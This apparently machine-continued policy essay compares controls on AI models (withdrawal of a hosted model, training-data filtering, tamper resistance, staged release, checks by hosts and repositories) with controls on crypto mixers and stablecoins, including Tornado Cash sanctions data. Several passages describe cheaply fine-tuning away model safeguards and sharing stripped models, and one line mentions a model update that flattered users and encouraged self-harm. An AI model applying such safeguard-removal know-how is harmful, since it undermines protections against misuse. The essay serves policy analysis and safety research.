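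On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

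This shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, then let selected users back in and have the model return with a better filter. It is much weaker evidence that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check. A withdrawal would matter far more if someone found a general way around Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic says the underlying model is better at hacking than any other model.

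The letter worked because every request to Fable 5 passed through servers that one company controlled or authorised. A similar order could not have recalled published weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could have ordered it and American hosting sites to delete them, but people would have had three days to download them. Their copies would have kept working without contacting Anthropic, and nobody would have had a complete list of who held them. The new classifier wouldn't have helped, because each user would have had to choose to install it. The government could only have banned possession and searched for copies one machine at a time, including in countries where American law doesn't apply.

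A 2025 US rule restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted publicly available ones, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Its strictest limits therefore applied to models that a company could still withdraw. The Trump administration soon rescinded the rule.

Sceptics reasonably reply that people who have seen a government switch off a model may prefer one that nobody can switch off. According to an article in Lawfare, the ban damaged trust among users around the world, even though the government reversed it. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged its customers to use open-weight models. One badly justified withdrawal could therefore push many lawful users, and probably some unlawful ones, towards models without interface controls.

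Shevlane anticipated the related objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and answered that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. For the public to have a say, someone must be able to enforce its decisions, and governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This is reasonable in principle, but in June one government department made its decision about access in a secret letter, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

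### Delay

Interface controls can also give defenders time before an ungated version catches up. Anthropic, for example, decided to give cyberdefenders the less restricted Mythos 5. The extra time helps if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses, and if the fixes still work once attackers have an equally capable model.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 150 a month while a filter stops attackers from using the model to find them. If attackers get an equally good model after one month, 850 flaws remain. If they get it after five months, a delay within the range AISI measured for hacking skills, 250 remain. A fixed flaw stays fixed, so the delay has a lasting benefit even though the filter eventually stops mattering. Without any fixes, the delay would only postpone the attacks.

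A sceptic would reply that 250 flaws may be enough for an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Many hospitals and small firms are also slow to install available fixes. Delay probably helps less against biological weapons, because no software update protects people from them and a few months is little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

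## The case for controlling the core or the services around it

Some people accept that users will get around an interface control and want to move the control elsewhere. A developer can build it into the core, so that every copy includes it. Or a government can impose it on a service that people need even when they use the ungated version, as regulators do when they get banks to block payments to illegal casinos. Companies that run large AI models for customers provide such a service, as do crypto companies that issue digital dollars.

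### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

People can often undo a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it to the model first.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch on data with and without texts related to dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

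Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Another AI model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these words to need a second check and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and let through those that contained only ordinary biology. Because a word search takes so little computation, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

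The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they dropped every document the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. They used the classifier in only one version of the model, for roughly the last tenth of the data, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to about 5%.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons, not on whether they could help build a weapon. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of the questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside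 biology.

The more important test was whether the ignorance would last. The researchers trained the filtered models further on the kind of text they had removed, and the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training had lasted. The effect also survived retraining on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model to its own needs.

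Ten times as long is still a short time. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that the computing is cheap and suggested that the texts might be the main obstacle, since the research dataset and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker wouldn't need the tests, but real weapons knowledge is probably harder to collect than a harmless substitute. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is.

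Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards held up against a determined tester. This weakness matters less if the user could have found and understood the passage without the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would be less useful to an attacker than a knowledgeable one, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

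Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrower topics or for general behaviour such as toxic language. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that has never learned how exploits work would be bad at finding flaws to fix. Filtering is therefore much more promising against biological weapons than against the sort of misuse that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5.

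Data filtering requires only the developer's cooperation, but requires it before training starts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most leading labs already do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked that the filtering worked.

### What lawful users lose

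Virologists have lawful uses for much of what a biosecurity filter removes. The best evidence comes from protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and which developers usually release with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained such models with and without viral proteins. The largest filtered model was clearly worse than its unfiltered counterpart at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins. Vaccine researchers could well want those predictions.

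The loss grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only $47 to $79. This weakens the safeguard, but it also means that a lawful researcher with some technical skill can undo the loss. The safeguard mainly affects people who can't retrain a model, including most doctors, most students and most would-be attackers.

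Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a stronger method in *DETER*. They filtered out medical texts, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and also adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed texts. With about a billion parameters, the model needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining to recover, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is 20 times as much, but only about 0.01% of what the model originally trained on. The model also became worse at biology, though much less so than at medicine. If a developer used this method on dangerous virology, the model would probably become worse at ordinary virology too.

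Several research groups are trying to reduce the loss of useful knowledge that filtering causes. Dangerous words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes individual words or parts of words can keep the rest of the text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model that stores what it learns about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in separate modules, any of which a developer can leave out. In tests with up to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module left out closely matched one trained on filtered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes using one training run to produce both a full model for vetted users and a version for everyone else that lacks most of the dangerous knowledge.

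This would suit a virologist who passes the vetting. However, it brings back the identity check, and the developer has to keep the full version on guarded servers, because one leaked copy would make it available to everyone. The control in the core then protects only the public version, and the full version still depends on a control at the interface.

### Training models to withstand modification

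Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to modify, which would let them add protection without training a new model from scratch. This hasn't worked well so far. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these methods often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Methods that do better tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

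This is probably because training at this stage mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well a particular model would withstand deliberate harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing for this before release.

Since one person can remove a safeguard and share the result, the cost of removal hardly matters to anyone else. If somebody spends $80 and 1,000 people download the modified model, the cost is 8 cents per download. A safeguard that cost $1 million to remove would offer more protection, since few people with that much money would spend it on a model for strangers. Current safeguards cost far less than that to remove. The protection any such method can provide is also limited, because an attacker won't pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to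 train a similar model without one.

A method that successfully made open-weight models resist harmful changes would also burden lawful users. People modify these models to work in less common languages or on specialised tasks, and the method may make some of those changes harder too.

### Releasing a model in stages

If developers can't make a published model safe against modification, they can at least be slower to publish it. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones after testing. Developers would release a green model, whose risk is acceptable even after modification, with open weights. They would release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one.

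Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a document Z.AI co-wrote, which doesn't say what the partners found or whether anything changed as a result.

A staged release is useful mainly because the developer can still reverse it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

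Staging can therefore stop harms that testers or early users notice in time. Once the weights are out, the remaining benefit is whatever defenders did with the extra weeks or months. Until the release, people without the right connections have to wait, and so does anyone who needs to run the model offline. A small university in a poor country is less likely to be on a list of vetted partners than a large American security company.

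A developer can give people partial access to a model before releasing it in full. One way is to keep some of the model on the developer's server while the rest runs on the user's device, though this is slow and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another is to publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight models.

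### Mixers that screen their users' money

Some crypto developers have tried to build screening into the mixer itself. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) describes two such systems, which screen at opposite ends of the process.

Railgun, which launched in 2021, screens money on the way in. It added a system called proof of innocence in May 2023, which works as follows:

1. A user sends money to Railgun.
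2. The system compares the money's history with blacklists from companies that trace crypto payments.
3. If the money has links to a known hack, a scam or a sanctioned address, the system rejects it.
4. If not, the user can later prove to an exchange that the money passed this check, without revealing any other transactions.

Privacy Pools, which launched in March 2025, screens money on the way out:

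1. The pool accepts every deposit.
2. Outside companies check the deposits and decide which ones look clean.
3. To withdraw, a user proves mathematically that their money came from one of the clean deposits, without revealing which.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 deposits and the screening company approves 950 of them. An honest user can still hide among those 950, but a thief whose deposit is among the other 50 can't produce the proof.

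The difference matters because tracing stolen money takes time. A thief who deposits money ten minutes after a hack may get past a check at the entrance, because no blacklist includes the money yet. A check at the exit gives investigators until the thief withdraws to trace it. But an honest user could then put money into the pool before discovering that the screening company doesn't approve of it.

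In 2025, Railgun had about 70% of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network, Tornado Cash had 25% and Privacy Pools had 5%. These figures don't measure how much money went through each mixer, and they leave out the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, which had nearly half of all mixer volume by then. Railgun's success probably has causes besides screening, since its use jumped in October 2025, after the Ethereum Foundation had built it into a set of wallet tools.

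A launderer can avoid both systems by using Tornado Cash, which still accepts anybody's money. The main advantage of these systems is that lawful users can leave Tornado Cash without giving up their privacy. The launderers who stay then have fewer people to hide among, and lawful users lose much less than they would if every mixer disappeared. But lawful users have little reason to switch unless enough exchanges ask where money came from and accept the proof as an answer.

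They also have to trust the companies that keep the lists. A company may flag an honest shopkeeper because a customer once paid with stolen coins, and a government could press it to flag donations to the opposition. Wu and Bear call this reliance a point of centralisation in systems that otherwise have no one in charge. Competing list-keepers might help, but an exchange can still decide whose lists it accepts.

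### Freezing digital dollars

A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to keep a steady price, usually one US dollar. USDT and USDC, the two largest, make up over 80% of the market. Each is issued by a company that holds reserves and controls the token's smart contract. The company can add an address to a blacklist in the contract, which stops that address from sending its tokens. This works even if the owner has never used the company's website, because the contract enforces the blacklist.

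Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, collected the freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. After removing addresses that didn't fit their study, including those the companies had later unfrozen, they counted $1.41 billion in frozen USDT at 1,990 addresses and $108 million in USDC at 123. Ether in a mixer can't be frozen this way, because no company issues ether.

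The companies were often too late. At least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. A freeze is an ordinary transaction that has to wait to be processed on the blockchain, and the owner of the money can pay to have a transfer processed sooner. Several people must also approve a USDT freeze, and the first approval is visible on the blockchain, so an attentive target may get a warning.

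Wu and colleagues found only nine last-minute races to move money before a freeze, in which about $26 million escaped. Owners of USDT addresses moved far more between about one day and 88 days before the freeze. Those transfers came to $1.55 billion, slightly more than the companies froze. Some were probably ordinary business, but the blockchain doesn't show why someone moved money. Faster processing would still save only a small part of this money, and to save more, the companies would have to identify criminals sooner.

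Of the $4.05 billion that left these addresses over the whole period, the researchers traced $309 million to exchanges that follow the rules on customer checks, and only about $40 million to mixers and exchanges that don't check identities. They couldn't identify most of the recipients. Even so, quite a few people who were about to have their money frozen seem to have chosen a service that could ask for their passport, presumably because they wanted to sell their tokens. This is encouraging for anyone who wants controls on exchanges.

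Freezing requires the cooperation of just two companies, which makes it one of the easiest of these controls to organise but also gives those companies a lot of power. Wu and colleagues could match only 41 of the 2,113 addresses to the public US sanctions list and another 139 to court records. A further 461 showed signs of a common phishing trick, but about 70% had no public explanation. The police may have had good reasons to ask for many of these freezes, and a public explanation could have warned other suspects. But if a company freezes someone's savings by mistake, that person may not know whom to convince. The researchers left out addresses that the companies later unfroze, so their figures can't show how often such mistakes happen.

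People who worry about having their funds frozen can hold ether or a stablecoin that no company controls. But the price of ether swings, and the market for such stablecoins is much smaller. These drawbacks matter to a launderer with $50 million, though perhaps not enough to deter them.

### Companies that run open-weight models for others

The chips needed to run the largest open-weight models are so expensive that most people who want to use these models have to rent hardware or pay a company to run them. Such a company can check, filter and ban its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. Tse and colleagues consider such checks by hosts and repositories the main controls that remain once a developer has published the weights.

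A legal duty to carry out these checks would mostly affect people who want a powerful model but can't run it themselves. It would not affect small models on home computers, or a state or rich criminal group with its own data centre. As small models improve, it would cover less of what people can do with AI.

Many companies would have to take part. If nine hosts check their customers and a tenth advertises that it doesn't, people with something to hide will go to the tenth. This is still more hopeful than trying to control a downloaded file, because a government can pursue a host much as it would an offshore casino. Companies that only rent out chips have a harder time checking their customers. They can verify a customer's identity and payment, but they would have to inspect the customer's private work to find out which model is running and what it is doing.

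That would be a heavy burden on lawful customers, some of whom chose an open-weight model because they didn't want an AI company to read their data. Even ordinary filters would bring back the false positives that annoy programmers on closed services. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines would avoid these problems, but a small clinic that can't afford the machines would face them.

It is also unclear who should be responsible when a modified model causes harm. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks. This rule doesn't obviously cover a host that runs someone else's modified model without changing it further. Without a clear duty, a careful host mainly bears extra costs and loses customers to less careful hosts.

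### Model repositories

Repositories such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope can also remove models, as some have done with models made for sexual deepfakes. Removal mainly stops casual users, and other people can upload the file again under a new name.

Finding the right models to remove is hard. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Casper and colleagues say that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. Testing every upload properly would take a lot of computing power.

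Licences don't solve this either. A developer can forbid harmful uses, but Tse and colleagues note that the restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. Software that traces a modified model to its original could help repositories find close relatives of a model they have removed. People who try to evade it can, so it will probably work best against careless uploaders.

A strict repository would also inconvenience some people trying to make AI safer. Researchers study models without safeguards to learn how dangerous they are, and security teams may use them because ordinary models refuse too many legitimate requests. A repository could give such people access after an identity check, but that would mean more work for the repository and less privacy for the users.

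### Developers who do not take part

Controls in the core depend on developers adopting them, and a developer in another country may see no reason to. Özcan and colleagues want companies to publish weights only when they can show that it is safe, but admit that there is no common standard for this. A company can publish a model after hardly any testing even if another company has decided that a similar one is too dangerous to publish. Developers outside China can be careless too. When Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework.

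One such developer can undo much of what the others achieve, since attackers will use its model instead. If that developer is a year behind, the others have delayed attackers by a year, at least for abilities that only the newest models have.

However, it is easier to persuade a few dozen developers than millions of users, and some Chinese organisations are clearly interested. Z.AI helped write the framework that recommends filtering and staged release, and a Chinese national standards committee has called for model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules. Whether other companies join in will depend partly on what it costs them. A company that delays a release for safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Filtering is cheaper, and if the results from small models hold for large ones, a developer could remove dangerous biology and still sell a model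 that writes code just as well. Filtering is therefore the easiest of these measures to ask of a foreign competitor, even though it currently costs an attacker little to reverse.

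## How many users left Tornado Cash after the sanctions

Because every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal is public, researchers can measure how much use fell once the convenient route closed. They all found a large fall, but they disagree about its size, whether users came back, and even whether the pools gained or lost money.

### How the mixer hides a payment

An Ethereum address is like a bank account with public statements. A friend who pays you back for dinner learns your address, and can then look up what you hold and whom you pay. Tornado Cash breaks the link between an old address and a new one. It has separate pools for deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether. A user who makes a deposit keeps a secret called a note. When they withdraw, their software uses the note to produce a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the user knows the note for a deposit that nobody has withdrawn yet,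 without revealing anything else, including which deposit it was.

If people could deposit any amount, an observer could match 37.2 ether going in with 37.2 ether coming out. Because each pool accepts only a fixed amount, a withdrawal could belong to any deposit still in the pool. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues call these deposits the anonymity set in their 2024 New York Fed paper, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who is behind a withdrawal.

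Users can lose their anonymity by withdrawing within minutes or by reusing an old address. Waiting helps because other people deposit and withdraw in the meantime, but it helps much less in a pool with little activity. The number of people also matters more than the number of deposits, since a thief who makes 500 of a pool's 1,000 deposits can hide only among the other 500.

### The April 2022 website screen

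In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million in crypto from the Ronin bridge, which players of the game Axie Infinity used to move money to and from Ethereum. On 14 April the US government identified the wallet holding the stolen money as belonging to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, and added the wallet to its sanctions list. The next day Tornado Cash announced that its website would turn away sanctioned addresses, of which there were 24, according to Fernau's *Ethereum Mixer Blocks North Korean Hacker Group Behind $600M Axie Infinity Heist*.

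This is a clear example of an interface control because the website checked addresses against a list from Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, while the pools stayed unchanged. Blockworks' *Tornado Cash Spins Up Sanctions-compliant Web Interface* pointed out that people could still reach the pools through other front ends. The screening began early enough to matter, since 144,000 of the 173,000 stolen ether were still in the wallet that day.

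The screen didn't stop the thieves. A week later, cryptonewz (2022) reported that they were sending ether from the sanctioned wallet to an intermediary address, and from there to Tornado Cash. The Treasury responded by sanctioning three more addresses that had received large transfers from the first wallet during that week. But anyone can create a new address for free in seconds, so a list of addresses is always out of date. The thieves may not have needed another front end, because the screen checked only whether an address was on the list, not where its money had come from.

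According to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations*, US prosecutors later alleged that founders Roman Storm and Roman Semenov introduced the screen so they could announce they were complying with sanctions, while agreeing in private chats that it wouldn't work.

This is a very strong example for the sceptics, though it involves a very weak control and one of the most determined attackers in the world. A check on the money's history, like the one Railgun now uses, would have been harder to dodge. The thieves' main difficulty was probably the amount they had stolen. Mixing 173,000 ether takes 1,730 deposits of 100 ether. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the pools together held only about 221,000 ether that August, so there was too little of other people's ether to hide such a large sum easily.

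### How far use fell

The sanctions of 8 August 2022 were much broader than the screen. They banned Americans from any dealings with the mixer, including its pools. The main websites also went offline.

Brownworth and colleagues used Ethereum records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare weekly averages before and after the sanctions announcement. Deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to about 70.

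Liu and colleagues also looked only at Ethereum but covered the whole sanctions period, comparing its 957 days with the 966 days before it. Deposits fell by 71%, from 3.49 million ether to 1.01 million, and the number of depositing addresses fell by 77%.

Cristodaro and colleagues counted Tornado Cash transactions on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, up to June 2025. They report that transactions fell by more than 90% on each within a month.

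Most of the gap between 72% and 90% comes from the starting point. Cristodaro and colleagues say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, and the New York Fed's later figure of 307 a week is 92% below that. But 3,800 a week over the 138 weeks before the sanctions would add up to more than 520,000 deposits, and Cristodaro and colleagues count only about 202,000 on Ethereum up to June 2025, so the 3,800 figure must describe busy weeks.

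Measuring from a peak exaggerates the loss, because busy weeks don't last. An average that goes back to early 2020 probably understates it, because it includes months when few people had heard of the mixer. The two longer comparisons are safer to quote, but 72% is not an estimate of the effect on a typical week in mid-2022.

Cristodaro and colleagues also say that activity in the 100-ether pool almost vanished on Ethereum, which would mean the biggest users left. This looks exaggerated. The totals from Liu and colleagues average about 23 ether per deposit both before and after the sanctions. The later total also requires at least about 6,500 deposits of 100 ether, or nearly 50 a week.

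Wu and Bear report that daily transactions on all Ethereum mixers together fell by 48%, comparing the averages for the whole periods before and during the sanctions. For the original version of Tornado Cash, they report a fall of 97%, which they present as an immediate effect. If everyone who left Tornado Cash had switched to another Ethereum mixer, the total for all mixers would not have fallen.

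It doesn't cover people who stopped using mixers and hid their money in other ways. Wu and Bear say that criminals first moved to other mixers, which governments then sanctioned or seized. By 2025, they say, the most sophisticated criminals had mostly switched to decentralised exchanges and to bridges, which move money between blockchains. So clearly not everyone who left moved to another mixer, but nobody has a figure for displacement to all the alternatives combined.

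### Did the users come back?

The US lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no rebound and concluded that lost confidence is hard to restore. But their data ended three months after that date, and more recent figures look quite different.

TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*, published in June 2026, tracks Tornado Cash's share of all money sent to mixers on any blockchain. That share fell from around half before the sanctions to about 16% by the end of 2022. It passed 40% in late 2025, then fell back to just over 20% in 2026. The total sent to mixers fell from more than $3 billion a quarter in 2021 to about $1 billion for much of 2023 and 2024, then rose towards $2.7 billion in 2025. If the 40% share and the $2.7 billion total both hold for late 2025, Tornado Cash was taking in around $1.1 billion a quarter, compared with perhaps $1.5 billion in 2021.

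The claim that Tornado Cash never recovered was reasonable in mid-2025 but is now out of date, at least for money. More than $700 million went into the mixer in roughly the first five months of 2026. That figure comes from TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing money through mixers and so benefits if people think mixers are busy. It is also in dollars, so it is affected by large swings in the price of ether. A few large depositors could account for most of the returning money, even if most users stayed away.

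### Who stayed

Liu and colleagues studied 80 attacks on Ethereum during the sanctions, each with losses above $100,000, from a list kept by the security company BlockSec. Victims got their money back in nine cases, and the thief kept it in another 11. In 47 of the remaining 60 cases, or 78%, the thief laundered the money mainly through Tornado Cash. In 35 cases the thief had also used the mixer beforehand to fund the attack with untraceable ether.

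Thieves also accounted for much of the traffic on the busiest days. On 8 August 2024, two years after the sanctions began, whoever had robbed the Nomad bridge deposited about 14,500 ether, while all other users together deposited 72.

The 78% is strong evidence that criminals could still use the mixer and that many wanted to. It doesn't prove that the sanctions failed to deter criminals, though people often quote it as proof, because there is no matching figure for the years before the sanctions. If the share used to be 95%, some thieves were deterred. The figure also counts a $100,000 theft the same as a $100 million one, so it can be true even if the biggest thieves have stopped using the mixer, as Wu and Bear believe.

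Wu and Bear checked where depositors had got their ether. Before the sanctions, about 14% had received it from a centralised exchange, a company such as Coinbase that usually checks its customers' identities. Afterwards, fewer than 3% had. The share whose ether came from addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%. The remaining users also tended to make their first deposit within a day of creating a wallet, which is consistent with wanting to stay anonymous.

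This is the composition effect, but it is easy to overstate. If the 77% fall in depositing addresses applies to the same depositors, there were 23 after the sanctions for every 100 before. The number with exchange money fell from 14 to fewer than one, a drop of about 95%, and the number without it fell from 86 to about 22, a drop of about 74%. Either most of the depositors without exchange money were lawful too, or quite a few people with something to hide also left.

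Some of the exchange customers may not have left. After August 2022, anyone who withdrew from an exchange straight into a sanctioned mixer risked losing their account. Customers could reduce that risk by sending the money to a new address first, and lawful users who did so would be counted among the unknowns.

The 71% fall in total use doesn't show how much illicit use fell. Wu and Bear cite a St. Louis Fed estimate that about 70% of the money going through Tornado Cash before the sanctions was not illicit. On that basis, about 1.05 million of the 3.49 million ether deposited before the sanctions was illicit. Deposits during the sanctions totaled 1.01 million ether. Illicit use barely changed if criminals owned all of that, but fell by about half if they owned only half of it, so b in the formula could be close to zero or well above 0.5.

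### Did the pools lose money or gain it?

The amount of money in the pools matters because launderers need other people's deposits to hide among. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their money within 18 months, and that balances kept falling after the sanctions ended. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four pools held more on average after the sanctions than before. Wu and Bear report that deposits exceeded withdrawals throughout the sanctions period.

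Figures from Liu and colleagues imply that Tornado Cash's pools held about 221,000 ether on the day of the sanctions and about 144,000 when the sanctions ended, a fall of about 35%.

Cristodaro and colleagues list deposits and withdrawals that leave about 148,000 ether in the Ethereum pools in June 2025. A loss of two-thirds would have left less than 74,000 by early 2024. The balance would then have had to double by June 2025, which doesn't fit their account of a continuous decline.

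The New York Fed result is correct but makes the mixer seem to have done better than it did. The result's pre-sanctions average goes back to January 2020, when the pools held little money. The 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, lost about 4,300 ether, while the three smaller pools together gained about 2,400.

Wu and Bear's finding of net inflows in most months is compatible with an initial rush of withdrawals. Brownworth and colleagues describe this pattern, with mass withdrawals when the sanctions came and a gradual recovery afterwards. Most likely, then, many people withdrew their money in August 2022 and the pools slowly refilled, but did not return to their pre-sanctions level before the sanctions ended.

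They have since passed it. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) put the money in the four pools at about $444 million in early December 2026, which is roughly 300,000 ether at that day's price.

Launderers could still use the smaller pools of 2025. In June 2025 the 100-ether pool had about 1,300 deposits waiting, enough to hide a small theft if they belonged to many different people. But only around 300 deposits a week were arriving across all four pools, down from about 1,100, so a launderer had to wait much longer for the same number of new deposits to hide among. A control can hurt even those who ignore it by reducing scale, which seems to have made the mixer slower and riskier to use.

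A weakness in Tornado Cash's cryptography may empty its pools more thoroughly than the sanctions did. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the type of cryptography the mixer uses is vulnerable to attack with today's computers, although Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. Someone who could forge the mixer's withdrawal proofs could take other people's deposits. The developers can't repair the pools because they gave up the power to change them in 2020, which is also why no government can switch the program off.

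### Why people left

Within days of each other, the websites disappeared, using the mixer became illegal for Americans, and Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of its developers. The Record reported that he was arrested on money laundering charges. Around the same time, some exchanges began to block transactions with the mixer, as did companies that pass messages between wallets and the blockchain. The studies measure the combined effect of these events, and none of them can separate out the effect of closing the website.

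Use fell by almost as much on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which depend less on American companies, as it did on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues think this is partly because people use the same wallets on all three blockchains, and partly because the mixer's reputation suffered everywhere. Most of the sanctions' prohibitions applied only to Americans, so the fall of over 70% probably includes many people who could legally have kept using the mixer. Some of them may have been afraid anyway, and others may have stopped because the website was gone.

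Hardly anyone came back in the three months after the sanctions were lifted in March 2025, so fear of breaking them can't have been the only thing keeping people away by then. Prosecutors were still pursuing the developers, though, and some former users had presumably settled on another mixer.

The fall of around 70% is probably larger than a change to an interface would achieve on its own, which limits what we can conclude about AI from this case. A company that adds a filter to its chatbot makes one route to the capability less convenient, but it doesn't threaten to prosecute people who use a different model, and nobody arrests that model's developers.

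### Screens on other websites

After withdrawing ether from Tornado Cash, some users moved it to services that had interface controls of their own. Uniswap and 1inch, two decentralised exchanges, filter out sanctioned addresses on their official websites. Liu and colleagues nevertheless traced about 103,000 ether from sanctioned sources, nearly all of it from Tornado Cash, into Uniswap and 77,000 into 1inch. Users blocked by the website can send instructions directly to the exchange's smart contracts.

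Centralised exchanges can't be bypassed in this way, and their controls seem to have had more effect. Of about 123,000 ether that Liu and colleagues followed into 16 of these exchanges, Coinbase and Kraken, which are American and strict, received just over 1%. FixedFloat and eXch, which let people swap crypto without showing any ID, received 39%. Strict checks kept money out of the exchanges that used them, but much of it went to exchanges without them. Some users also tested the checks with a small payment first, including nearly half of those who made several deposits at KuCoin.

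The screens also caught people who had never used the mixer. In the 48 hours after the sanctions, pranksters or protesters sent small amounts from the 0.1-ether pool to the Ethereum Foundation, big exchanges and ordinary users, none of whom could refuse them. This cost only 12 ether, but the addresses that received it held at least 9 million ether. Websites that treated any contact with Tornado Cash as suspicious then had to either block innocent people, as the lending service Aave's website did, or stop relying on the filter.

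### Cooperation further from the user

Several parties handle a payment before it is added to the blockchain, and any of them could in principle refuse a Tornado Cash transaction. Companies called builders collect waiting transactions and assemble them into blocks. For each new block, the network randomly picks a proposer, who usually takes the builder's block that pays the most without seeing its contents. About 7,500 computers, called nodes, then check the block and add it to their copies of the blockchain.

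Brownworth and colleagues examined who avoided helping Tornado Cash transactions along after the sanctions. They found that cooperation with the sanctions weakened with distance from the user. Users reacted most, followed by builders and then proposers, and there was no visible cooperation among nodes.

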